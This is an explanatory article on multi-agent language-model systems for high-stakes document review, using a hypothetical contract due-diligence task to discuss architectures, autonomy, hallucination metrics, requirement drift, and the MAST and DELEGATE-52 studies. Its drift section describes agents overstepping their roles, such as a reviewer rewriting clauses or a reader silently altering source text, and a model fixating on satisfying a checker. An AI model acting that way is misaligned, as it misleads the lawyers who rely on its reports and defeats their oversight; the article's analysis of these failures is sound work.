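# Limiting autonomy and controlling hallucination in multi-agent language-model systems for high-stakes document analysis

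## What multi-agent document analysis is

Multi-agent document analysis is the use of several cooperating AI programs, each built on a language model, to read a collection of documents and report on their contents. The documents are typically contracts, company filings or medical records. One program may open the files, another may pick out the relevant passages, and a third may write up the findings. Organisations that run such systems commonly restrict what the programs may decide for themselves, which sources they may use and when a person must approve the work. They reason that a program with fewer decisions to make has fewer chances to invent a fact or stray from the request. How far this is true depends on how the systems work.

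Suppose one company is buying another. The buyer's lawyers receive 300 of the target's contracts and ask a group of agents to find every change-of-control clause, quote each one word for word and report nothing else. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of test tasks in legal reasoning, describes such a clause as one that gives a party the right to terminate, or requires consent or notice, when a company in the contract goes through a merger, a stock sale, a transfer of substantially all its assets or something similar. The buyer cares because its purchase may trigger these clauses, and the target's largest customer could then be free to leave on the day the deal closes.

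Most of the text in those contracts is irrelevant to the request. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 510 contracts, 9,283 pages in all, that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Law students and lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause in them, and each kind took up about 0.25% of a contract on average. If the target's contracts are similar, the 300 come to about 5,500 pages, with perhaps fourteen pages of change-of-control language scattered among them.

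The lawyers want exact quotations because a single word can settle a dispute. Morgan Lewis' *Real World Litigation Impacts of Contract Clauses in Energy Contracts* (2023) recounts the American case of Laredo Ridge Wind, in which a utility's contracts required its consent to any transfer of a majority of the "direct ownership interests" in three energy companies. The owner sold a parent company instead. The court gave "direct" its ordinary meaning and held that the sale needed no consent. A summary that omitted the word would have misled the utility's lawyers about whether the sale needed consent.

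### The parts of the system

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a sequence. It writes by adding the predicted word to the text and then predicting again from the longer text. This procedure involves random sampling, so the same model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The model works from patterns it learned in training and from its prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies, and the procedure has no separate step for consulting a document such as a contract. The maximum length of the prompt is called the context window.

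Three hundred contracts will probably not fit into one prompt, so many systems retrieve passages from a document store. A program cuts the contracts into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search ranks the passages by the words they share with it or by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and copies the best matches into the model's prompt. A clause that the search ranks too low never reaches the model, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a clause from the exception that follows it.

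Tool calls let a model use functions in ordinary software, called tools, such as "search the store" or "open page 14 of contract 112". Developers describe the available tools in the prompt. The model writes the name of a tool and the details that tool needs, and software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. Because the model only writes the request, the software can also block it.

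The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in their survey *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools. A workable definition for document work is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. A step is one model call or one tool call.

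Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write this process as a loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step *t* the agent has a history hₜ, which begins with the task description. The model maps the history to an action, aₜ = π(hₜ), which produces an observation oₜ, such as the text of a page. The software then appends the action and observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), and shortens it when it outgrows the context window. Every action therefore depends on what remains in the history, including any misread pages.

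A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work or messages to one another. An orchestrator, which may be an agent itself or an ordinary program, assigns tasks to the others and collects their results. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital media, lists these advantages of dividing the work: agents can specialise, several can run in parallel, and developers can set each agent's tools and permissions separately. An agent that extracts clauses, for example, does not need permission to send e-mail. The drawback is that an agent does not automatically have what another has read, only what the other passed on.

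### Four ways to connect agents

Kim and colleagues distinguish multi-agent architectures by which agents may send messages to which others. In the table, *n* agents take up to *k* steps each, over *r* rounds of orchestration or *d* rounds of discussion. The counts of model calls are rough.

| Architecture | Permitted messages | How the results come together | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a collector | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them | *n* × *k*, plus one |
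| Centralised | Between the orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator hands out work in rounds and combines what comes back | *r* × *n* × *k*, plus *r* |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | The agents exchange views until they reach a consensus | *d* × *n* × *k*, plus one |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised form, plus some direct messages between agents | The orchestrator combines results that agents have partly discussed | As in the centralised form, plus the direct exchanges |

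With four agents and 300 contracts, the independent arrangement gives each agent 75 contracts and combines the four lists at the end. If one agent counts a ban on assigning the contract as a change-of-control clause and another does not, the combined list is inconsistent, and no part of the system can detect it. A centralised orchestrator sees all four lists and can send a batch back. It is also a single point of failure, because the other agents generally see only their own portion of the task and have little means of finding out if the orchestrator assigns the work badly.

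In the decentralised arrangement, the four agents could decide among themselves what counts as a change-of-control clause. The number of pairs that may need to communicate rises quickly as agents are added, from six pairs with four agents to 45 with ten. A hybrid might keep the orchestrator but let an agent checking a quotation directly query the agent that copied it.

IMDA describes another pattern, the sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Kim and colleagues have no separate category for it. In practice, a central program often runs the sequence and passes files between agents, which makes it a centralised system with a fixed order of work.

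### From fixed workflow to self-planning agent

A system's autonomy is how much it decides for itself, and for how many steps, before a person intervenes. This is separate from which agents are allowed to communicate with each other.

A fixed workflow lies at the low end of the scale. Developers write the order of the tasks into code, and the model carries out each task. The simplest such workflow in Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, is a chain of model calls, each of which works on the output of the one before, with optional checks in code between them. For the 300 contracts, the code might make three model calls per contract and one more for the final report, so the developers would know before the run begins that it will take 901 calls.

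A self-planning agent has the most autonomy. It receives the request and a set of tools and works out the procedure as it goes. It might search the store for the phrase "change of control", open only the contracts that turn up, look for amendments to those, and stop when it judges the list complete. Nobody can tell in advance how many steps this will take or whether the agent will open every contract. But it could also follow up a reference to a side letter that the developers had not thought of. Anthropic recommends such agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the steps, and advises setting a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations.

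Some writers, including Reid and colleagues, do not count a fixed workflow as an agent system. Much document work, however, falls between fixed workflows and autonomous agents. Developers may fix the order of the tasks but let each agent choose the steps within its task, such as which pages to open or whether to search again. IMDA likewise describes most systems in companies as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy.

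*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) divides the scale more finely, into five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is needed only when the agent wants permission for something risky, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for rating the risk of a company's own agents.

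Autonomy differs from what IMDA calls the action-space, the range of things that an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. Developers can restrict each separately. An agent that can only read one folder of contracts has a small action-space, but it may have complete freedom to choose which contracts to open, in what order and for how long.

### Why document work is high-stakes

Mistakes in document analysis can cost far more than the analysis did. Koley Jessen's *Balancing AI Efficiency with Human Judgment in M&A Due Diligence*, a law firm's article on company acquisitions, gives the example of an AI summary that rated a supplier contract as low-risk but omitted its change-of-control clause. In finance, Reid and colleagues describe an agent that summarises the market trends in a financial report flawlessly but cannot read graphs reliably. In their hypothetical manufacturing company,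 one agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K on a chart in a quarterly sales report, and a second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. A hypothetical medical example is an agent that condenses a hospital record into a referral letter and lists a drug that the patient's doctors stopped a month earlier.

Outputs like these would look normal, because a wrong figure or a summary with a missing clause is as well-formed as a correct one. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firm commentary, argues that polish makes errors easier to miss, because partners tend to skim a junior lawyer's tidy memo but would check a rough one line by line.

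The work itself does not expose the mistake either. A programmer can run automated tests on code that an agent has written and learn within minutes that it fails. No such test exists for whether a list of clauses is complete, so somebody has to read the contracts again. Otherwise the omission is discovered when a customer invokes the missing clause, after the buyer has paid. Filippazzo observes in *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* that legal claims after a deal typically stem from problems that existed before it closed.

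A particular person is also accountable for the result, such as the doctor who signs a referral letter or the lawyer who supervises the review in a company purchase. The Mondaq article cites the American Bar Association's rule on competence, which courts increasingly read as covering the tools a lawyer uses, and says "the AI missed it" is unlikely to carry much weight as a defence.

### One request, four agents

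The buyer's request has three requirements, and a report can fail each one separately. "Every" means no clause may be missing. "Word for word" rules out paraphrase. "Nothing else" limits the report to what the lawyers asked for. Suppose a central program sends the request through a reader, an extractor, a reviewer and a report writer, in that order.

The reader opens each file, turns scanned pages into text, and passes on the sections that might matter, with the contract number and page. It can't rely on headings alone to find them. In contract 112, a supply agreement, section 14.2 is headed "Assignment" and allows the supplier to terminate if the company transfers the agreement, "including by merger or by operation of law". By *LegalBench*'s description, this section belongs on the list, though it never uses the words "change of control". The file also contains a two-page side letter, and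 if the reader skips it, the other three agents will have no record of it.

The extractor picks the clauses that qualify from these sections and copies their wording into a record with the page number. Section 14.2 uses the capitalized term "Transfer", which section 1 defines over half a page. The clause cannot be understood without the definition, but the lawyers asked for clauses and didn't mention definitions. Either the extractor decides whether to include the definition, perhaps differently in different contracts, or the run stops and someone asks the lawyers.

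The reviewer receives the record and the source page, and checks that the quotation matches the page and that the clause is of the right kind. The errors it can catch depend on what it is allowed to open. A reviewer that sees only the extractor's records can reject a bad entry but cannot find a missing one.

The report writer turns the approved records into a document for the buyer's lawyers. If it added a risk rating for each clause, or a paragraph on which suppliers to approach first, it would depart from the lawyers' request, even if the additions were true and read naturally. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish contract analysis, which is finding the clauses, from counselling, which is judging what the clauses mean for a client's business. The lawyers asked for contract analysis and will do the counselling themselves.

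The lawyers receive a list. In a hypothetical example from the Mondaq article, a tool flags 47 change-of-control provisions across 300 contracts, which the article gives as a plausible number for a young company raising money. Three of the provisions do not exist, because the model put them together from language in neighbouring contracts, and the list omits two real ones in side letters. A lawyer who checks all 47 entries against the cited pages will catch the three false ones, but she has to go back to the contracts to find the two that are missing.

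## Hallucination in document work: what counts and how it is measured

The buyer's list has five errors. It includes three clauses that no contract contains and omits two real ones. A hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact although the documents or the world do not support it. The three invented clauses are therefore hallucinations, but the two omissions are not, because leaving out a clause is not a statement.

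Companies that sell legal AI tools have used the word more narrowly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found two senses in use at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. One executive appeared to mean only the invention of a case, statute or regulation, while another meant responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis, a rival company, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, a standard that a tool would meet even if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

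### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose contract 112 lets the supplier terminate within 30 days after a merger. A report that gives the period as 60 days contradicts the contract. If the report states that the supplier must first offer to renegotiate, and the contract doesn't address this, the statement is unsupported. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual technical terms, calling hallucinations intrinsic if they contradict the input and extrinsic if they lack outside support. A single passage is enough to prove a contradiction, but to show that a statement has no support, someone must read everything that might have supported it, including side letters.

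Faithfulness to a document is also different from truth about the world. Suppose a contract says the supplier's office is in Leeds, but the supplier has since moved to York. A report that places the office in Leeds is faithful to the contract but false, while one that places it in York, which the model might have picked up in training, is true but unfaithful. Magesh and colleagues measured truth about the world, because lawyers doing research want to know what the law is. They add that a study of contract analysis or summaries would do better to measure faithfulness to the text the tool receives.

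For the buyer's request, the two standards mostly give the same result, because each entry is a claim about what a contract contains. A working definition of a hallucination in such a review is therefore a statement that the system presents as fact but that a careful reader could not confirm from the documents.

"Documents" here has to mean the signed contracts. If the reader agent misreads "30 days" on a blurred scan as "80 days", the extractor may copy "80 days" exactly, staying faithful to its prompt but giving the lawyers a false statement. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it is supported by the passages supplied, regardless of their quality. Lawyers who will rely on a contract need a stricter test. Magesh and colleagues used one that judged the search and the writing together, so an answer that accurately repeated law from the wrong jurisdiction failed.

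### Omissions, misreadings and old sources

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts some omissions as hallucinations. It studies systems that turn a business problem described in words into a mathematical model and then into code, and it classes a missing constraint as a hallucination. That is reasonable in this field because the model represents the whole problem, and a missing constraint can change the answer. In contract review, it is more useful to separate omission from hallucination, because checking the entries on a list can reveal invented entries but not missing ones.

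Misreading a source can cause either a hallucination or an omission. Magesh and colleagues examined an answer from Westlaw's tool which stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. The answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the relevant source it cites. If the extractor had misread section 14.2 of contract 112 as irrelevant and dropped it, the result would have been an omission.

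Outdated sources are harder to classify. Mondaq mentions a termination clause that an amendment replaced two years later. A report that quotes the old clause as the wording of the original contract is correct. If it presents the clause as still in force and the amendment is in the file, the documents taken together contradict it. If the amendment is missing, the same claim is faithful to the documents but false, and no check against them will reveal the problem. LexisNexis' tool presented outdated law as current even though it had the newer source. It described a California ruling on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

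### Hard cases

A contract that starts on 1 March 2022 and runs for five years ends on 28 February 2027, even if it doesn't state that date. Reporting the date is not hallucination, because it follows from the text by arithmetic. Li and colleagues likewise exempt restatements that keep the meaning. An inference that needs a fact or a judgement from outside the documents is not exempt. For example, the contracts in the Laredo Ridge case required consent to a transfer of "direct ownership interests", and a report that they required consent to the sale of a parent company would have gone beyond that wording. The buyer's lawyers asked for exact quotations, so even a sound inference would be a false statement if it appeared in quotation marks.

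Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded when it makes a true claim but cites a source that does not support it, and they count it as a hallucination. Their example is an answer that correctly affirms a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The citation falsely indicates that the case supports the claim. In the contract review, a lawyer who follows a wrong page number to a paragraph about insurance may remove a real clause from the list. A true claim with no citation contains no such false statement, and Magesh and colleagues class it as incomplete.

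Attributing a real clause to the wrong contract is also a hallucination. If the report places the text of contract 112's section 14.2 in contract 113, it makes a false statement about contract 113 and may also leave contract 112 off the list. An automatic check that searched all 300 contracts for the quoted words would find them and approve the entry, so the check has to search only the contract that the entry names. LexisNexis' tool made a similar error when Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it offered a real case by a different judge.

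Finally, the report might state that contract 112 contains no change-of-control clause when it does contain one. This is both an omission and a hallucination, because the system has missed the clause and asserted something the contract contradicts. The statement is also hard to check, because no single passage can show that a clause is absent, so the lawyer must read the whole contract to confirm it. Westlaw's tool made a similar error when it stated that a Supreme Court decision did not mention an earlier case, although the court had expressly relied on that case.

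### Scoring claim by claim

To measure hallucination, evaluators often break an answer into claims and score each one. Jamshidi and colleagues describe one version of this procedure. A language model first splits the answer into short factual claims. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, replace pronouns with what they refer to, and discard fragments that assert nothing. Next, software converts each claim, and each fact in a verified reference list, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matches each claim to the reference fact with the most similar embedding.

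If even the best match falls below a set threshold, the claim counts as unsupported and its hallucination score h is 1. Otherwise it gets a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how clearly it matches one reference fact rather than several. The score for the whole answer is the mean:

H(t) = (h(c₁) + h(c₂) + … + h(cₙ)) / n

The complete method from Jamshidi and colleagues also compares claims with known hallucination patterns and adds the verdict of a language model acting as a judge.

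Similarity is a weak measure of support. "The supplier may terminate on a merger" and "the supplier may not terminate on a merger" differ by one word and are likely to have similar embeddings. The basic score can help to compare answers scored against the same list of reference facts, but it is not the share of claims that are false. With ten reference facts, a claim identical to one of them and unrelated to the other nine would score about 0.57 (taking similarities of 1 and 0, and logarithms to base 2), even though nothing is wrong with it.

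For contracts, a person can score more simply by marking each claim as supported or unsupported on the cited page and reporting the supported share. That share is easy to interpret, but it can stay high even when some entries are invented. Suppose each of the 47 entries makes five claims: the parties, the date, the type of contract, the location of the clause and its effect. In the three invented entries, the first three claims are true and the last two are false. Then six of 235 claims are false and 97.4% are supported, although about one entry in sixteen describes a clause that does not exist. Adding true background facts to every entry would raise the score without making the list any better.

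An average also gives the same weight to a wrong date and a wrong statement of who may terminate a contract. It can improve without accuracy improving. In the chains of agents that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, the hallucination score fell, but factual accuracy also fell slightly. The average doesn't count omissions either, because a missing clause contributes no claim to score.

### Precision and recall

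Two older measures deal with invention and omission separately. In the example, 46 of the 300 contracts contain a change-of-control clause. The system flags 47 contracts, 44 of them correctly, and misses two.

Precision = real clauses reported / all clauses reported = 44/47 = 93.6%

Recall = real clauses reported / all real clauses = 44/46 = 95.7%

Plain accuracy would be less informative, because most contracts have no such clause. The system classified 295 of the 300 contracts correctly (98.3%), but a system that flagged nothing would have scored 84.7%. A correct total is also weak evidence, because a system that reported 44 real clauses and two invented ones would still have matched the true count of 46. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that compare only the final number. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct value still contained a hallucination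 in the mathematics or the code.

A lawyer may worry more about the two omissions than the three inventions, even though recall is the higher of the two figures here. Each invented clause comes with a contract number and a page, so she can disprove it in minutes. If she failed to check, the buyer might ask a customer for consent it did not need, which would be embarrassing and might give the customer some leverage. If a consent requirement goes unreported, the buyer has no reason to ask and may close the deal in breach of a contract it is paying for. The harm depends on the contract, but recall gives a clause in the largest customer's contract the same weight as one in the office cleaning firm's.

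Whether inventions or omissions are worse depends on the type of legal work. In a court brief, an invented authority can be the worse error, and Magesh and colleagues mention a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. In the contract review, omissions are worse, partly because the lawyers check the items on the list.

Recall also takes more work to measure than precision, because someone has to read all 300 contracts to establish the true total of 46, instead of checking only the 47 entries. Mondaq recommends checking a random sample of the source documents for missed issues, but this helps less when the misses are few. If the lawyers read 50 of the 253 contracts that the system did not flag, they have about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the two missed clauses.

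### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, made the best-known measurement of hallucination in commercial legal products. In spring 2024 they tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal texts and pass them to a language model. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, which had no access to a legal database.

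The researchers compiled 202 questions. They took 40 word for word from *LegalBench* and a set of bar exam practice questions, and wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation so they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts such as the author of an opinion. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. When another grader independently relabelled 48 answers, the new labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time.

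The researchers had two reasons for not automating the grading. First, deciding whether a case supports a proposition takes legal judgement, such as telling the court's ruling from a passing remark. Second, the reason an answer was wrong often lay outside the cited document, in a later case that had replaced it.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and a single false statement was enough. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

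| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | 17% |

The ranges reflect small differences between figures in the paper. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so access to legal sources appeared to help.

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column largely because it often gave no usable answer. Without the incomplete answers, the hallucination rates are roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. A tool can lower its overall hallucination rate by declining to answer, which may be worthwhile for some users.

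Answer length also affects the hallucination rate when one false statement is enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly across words, the 21% rate for Lexis+ AI would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

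The causes of hallucination also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause for Westlaw, contributing to 61%, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant and helpful. Supplying the right source therefore did not ensure that the model reported it correctly.

The vendors objected, at first with some justification. The original version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, and a company spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the product was not intended for primary law research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for quoting an executive's claim about Westlaw's tool without acknowledging that they had not tested it. The researchers replied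 that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that tool three times. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool, which the company had called the right one for this work, had the 33% hallucination rate.

In response, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, put accuracy at approximately 90% in internal tests based on how customers use the product, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). VentureBeat's *Stanford study finds AI legal research tools prone to hallucinations* reports that he suggested the researchers had included types of question that the company rarely or never sees. LexisNexis told Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360, that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate than the study did. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* also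 publicised the finding that the company's tool had outperformed its rival's.

Dahn's objection is a good reason not to treat 33% as the rate a typical customer would see. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the rate across all legal queries. They were testing claims that these products eliminated or avoided hallucination, which a far lower rate would also have refuted. Thomson Reuters' own figure implies that about one answer in ten was inaccurate. Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence from the vendors that would let an outsider check such claims.

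The rates transfer poorly to the buyer's 300 contracts because they describe how products from spring 2024 answered research questions. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon after the tests, and evaluators have examined newer legal tools since 2025. None of the 202 questions required a tool to find every instance of something, so the study did not measure recall.

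## Drift from the user's requirements

Suppose the buyer's lawyers, who asked about all 300 contracts, instead receive a report titled "Change-of-control clauses in customer contracts". It accurately quotes 30 clauses and cites the right contract and page for each, but it omits another 16 in agreements with suppliers and landlords. Every statement in the report is true, but at some point after the request, the system narrowed the task to customer contracts.

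This is requirement drift, in which the work moves away from what the user asked for, whether or not any statement is false. An evaluator who scored the report claim by claim would give it full marks, although its recall against the original request is only 30/46, or 65%. If the title had described the report as covering all the change-of-control clauses in the 300 contracts, the title would have been false, so drift and hallucination can occur together.

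Agents drift when they perform a different task from the one the user set, or perform it on a different text from the one the user supplied. An extractor that overlooks a clause on a badly scanned page produces an incomplete list, but it hasn't drifted, because it was still doing the right job on the right document. The distinction affects how the failure can be fixed. Searching again might find the overlooked clause, but if the agents drifted by searching only customer contracts, repeating that search would leave out the same sixteen clauses.

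### How the work moves

The simplest kind of drift is a dropped condition. If the orchestrator tells the extractor to "find the change-of-control clauses in each contract", it omits the lawyers' requirement for exact wording, and the extractor may return accurate paraphrases instead. Conditions can also disappear during a long run, because the software may cut or condense the original request when it shortens an agent's history.

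Scope can widen as well as narrow. Many contracts forbid a party to assign the agreement but don't mention mergers or sales of shares. Suppose the extractor adds 60 of these bans, correctly labelled, because they are similar to the clauses the lawyers requested. The list grows from the 46 entries they requested to 106. Every entry is accurate, but the lawyers have more than twice as much to read.

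An agent can also act outside its role. Suppose the reviewer rewrites a bad entry itself instead of sending it back to the extractor. The new wording may be correct, but no agent has checked it, and the lawyers believe that one has. The reviewer can do this without using a forbidden tool, because it can write a replacement clause where it was only supposed to write comments on the record.

Silent alteration of the source text changes the material while the task stays the same. Suppose the reader, asked only to turn scanned pages into text, also tidies the wording and shortens "direct ownership interests" to "ownership interests". It would have removed the word that decided the Laredo Ridge case. The extractor could then copy the altered sentence exactly, and a reviewer who checked it against the reader's version rather than the scan would approve it. If the final report quoted that sentence,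 it would also misstate what the contract says.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

While copying section 14.2 of contract 112, the extractor finds a renewal deadline that falls next Friday. The lawyers asked only for change-of-control clauses, so adding the deadline to the report is drift, even if they would be glad to know about it. Drift is any departure from the request, whether or not it is worthwhile. A short note outside the list would be a reasonable compromise, since the lawyers would still have the report they asked for. Such notes are harder to justify as they multiply, and at two per contract the lawyers would receive 600. Writing to the supplier to renew the contract would be a much larger departure than warning the lawyers about the deadline.

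When a request is ambiguous, a system that adopts one reading has not drifted, because the user has not yet chosen between them. Suppose that 20 of the 300 contracts have expired. The lawyers may want them included, because an old agreement can still carry obligations, or they may consider them irrelevant. The system would drift if the lawyers chose one reading and it then went back to the other. If two agents adopt different readings, at least one will turn out to have done the wrong task, but nobody can tell which until the lawyers choose. Until then, the lawyers can object to a reading if the report states which one was used.

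Finally, two instructions may conflict. If the lawyers ask for a report of no more than ten pages that quotes about fourteen pages of clauses in full, every possible report departs from one instruction or the other, so the definition can't identify a correct output. The system has to return the conflict to the lawyers or choose for them. If it chooses and the report doesn't disclose this, the lawyers will think the report follows both instructions.

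A model trying to follow one instruction can fail to follow another, even when the two are compatible. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system for writing long stories in which a checking module reports inconsistencies and the model corrects them. When the module reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. The researchers suspected that repeated correction made the model focus on satisfying the checker. A reviewer agent that keeps sending entries back might have a similar effect on the extractor, which could address the latest complaint but neglect the lawyers' original conditions.

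### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It draws on traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote to one another and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks working mostly on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The researchers developed the categories by reading 150 traces closely, comparing their labels and revising the definitions where they disagreed. They also built a language-model judge to apply the taxonomy at scale, producing a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces.

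MAST lists fourteen failure modes in three groups. The first group's name changed from "specification issues" to "system design issues" between versions of the paper.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification, or system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; derailing from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
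| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Several of these failure modes correspond to kinds of drift. An extractor that paraphrases has disobeyed the task specification, and a reviewer that rewrites clauses has disobeyed its role. A system that silently picks one reading of an ambiguous request has failed to ask for clarification. None of the fourteen specifically covers altering the source text, which is a notable gap if the taxonomy is used for document work.

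The specification group accounted for a little over 40% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled, but not all of these were departures from the user's request. The group also includes agents that repeat finished steps, which was the most common failure mode, and agents that don't recognise when to stop. Direct disobedience of the task specification made up only about one failure in nine. Task derailment is also a form of drift, but it belongs to the second group.

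Six expert annotators took part, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree on 70% of labels by chance and actually agree on 96.4%, kappa is 0.264/0.3, or 0.88. This high value suggests that trained people can apply the definitions consistently. But the annotators had refined those definitions together, so it doesn't show that a newcomer would label the same traces the same way, or that fourteen is the right number of categories.

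A taxonomy of failures also cannot show how often systems fail. Specification problems could make up 40% of failures both in a system that fails in 2% of runs and in one that fails in 60%. Their share can also rise without the problems becoming more common. Suppose that specification problems cause 40 failures, misalignment 35 and poor verification 25. If the developers eliminate the verification failures, the share due to specification rises from 40% to 53%, though the agents follow their instructions no worse than before. To estimate how often a contract-review system drifts, researchers would need to count the runs that departed from the request in a representative set of contract reviews, including successful ones.

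The categories also depend on the systems that the researchers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST comes from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Repeating steps, losing the conversation history and resetting the conversation do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures arise only when agents work for different parties. For example, a seller's agent that withheld a side letter from the buyer's agent might serve the seller faithfully but fail the buyer.

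A failure may not fit neatly into MAST, even in the setting for which Cemri and colleagues designed it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the taxonomy to three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. Two cases clearly matched one of its groups. In the third, the agents' consensus moved towards a midpoint, and no single failure mode described this.

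### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) directly measures silent alteration, the kind of drift that MAST doesn't name. It tests how well language models preserve a document while editing it. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the model doesn't need.

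Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and experts would have had to write thousands of those. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that another instruction can reverse. In one accounting environment, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then receives the files with an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

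In symbols, the model turns the original document s into an edited document t by following a forward instruction x→, and then follows a backward instruction x← to produce a reconstruction ŝ:

t = LLM(s; x→), ŝ = LLM(t; x←)

Each call takes place in a new session with no memory of the last. One forward and one backward edit make a round trip, and the reconstruction from one round trip becomes the starting document for the next. The main experiment ran ten round trips, or 20 interactions, using a mixture of edits. The score after k interactions is the similarity between the original document and the current reconstruction:

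RS@k = sim(s, ŝ after k/2 round trips)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, or 100%. Each domain has its own similarity function. For a recipe, software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. A simple count of changed characters would not have separated these two edits in this way.

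All 19 models lost content. The table gives scores for six of them, and for one of the six when it worked with tools.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.4 with tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
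| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

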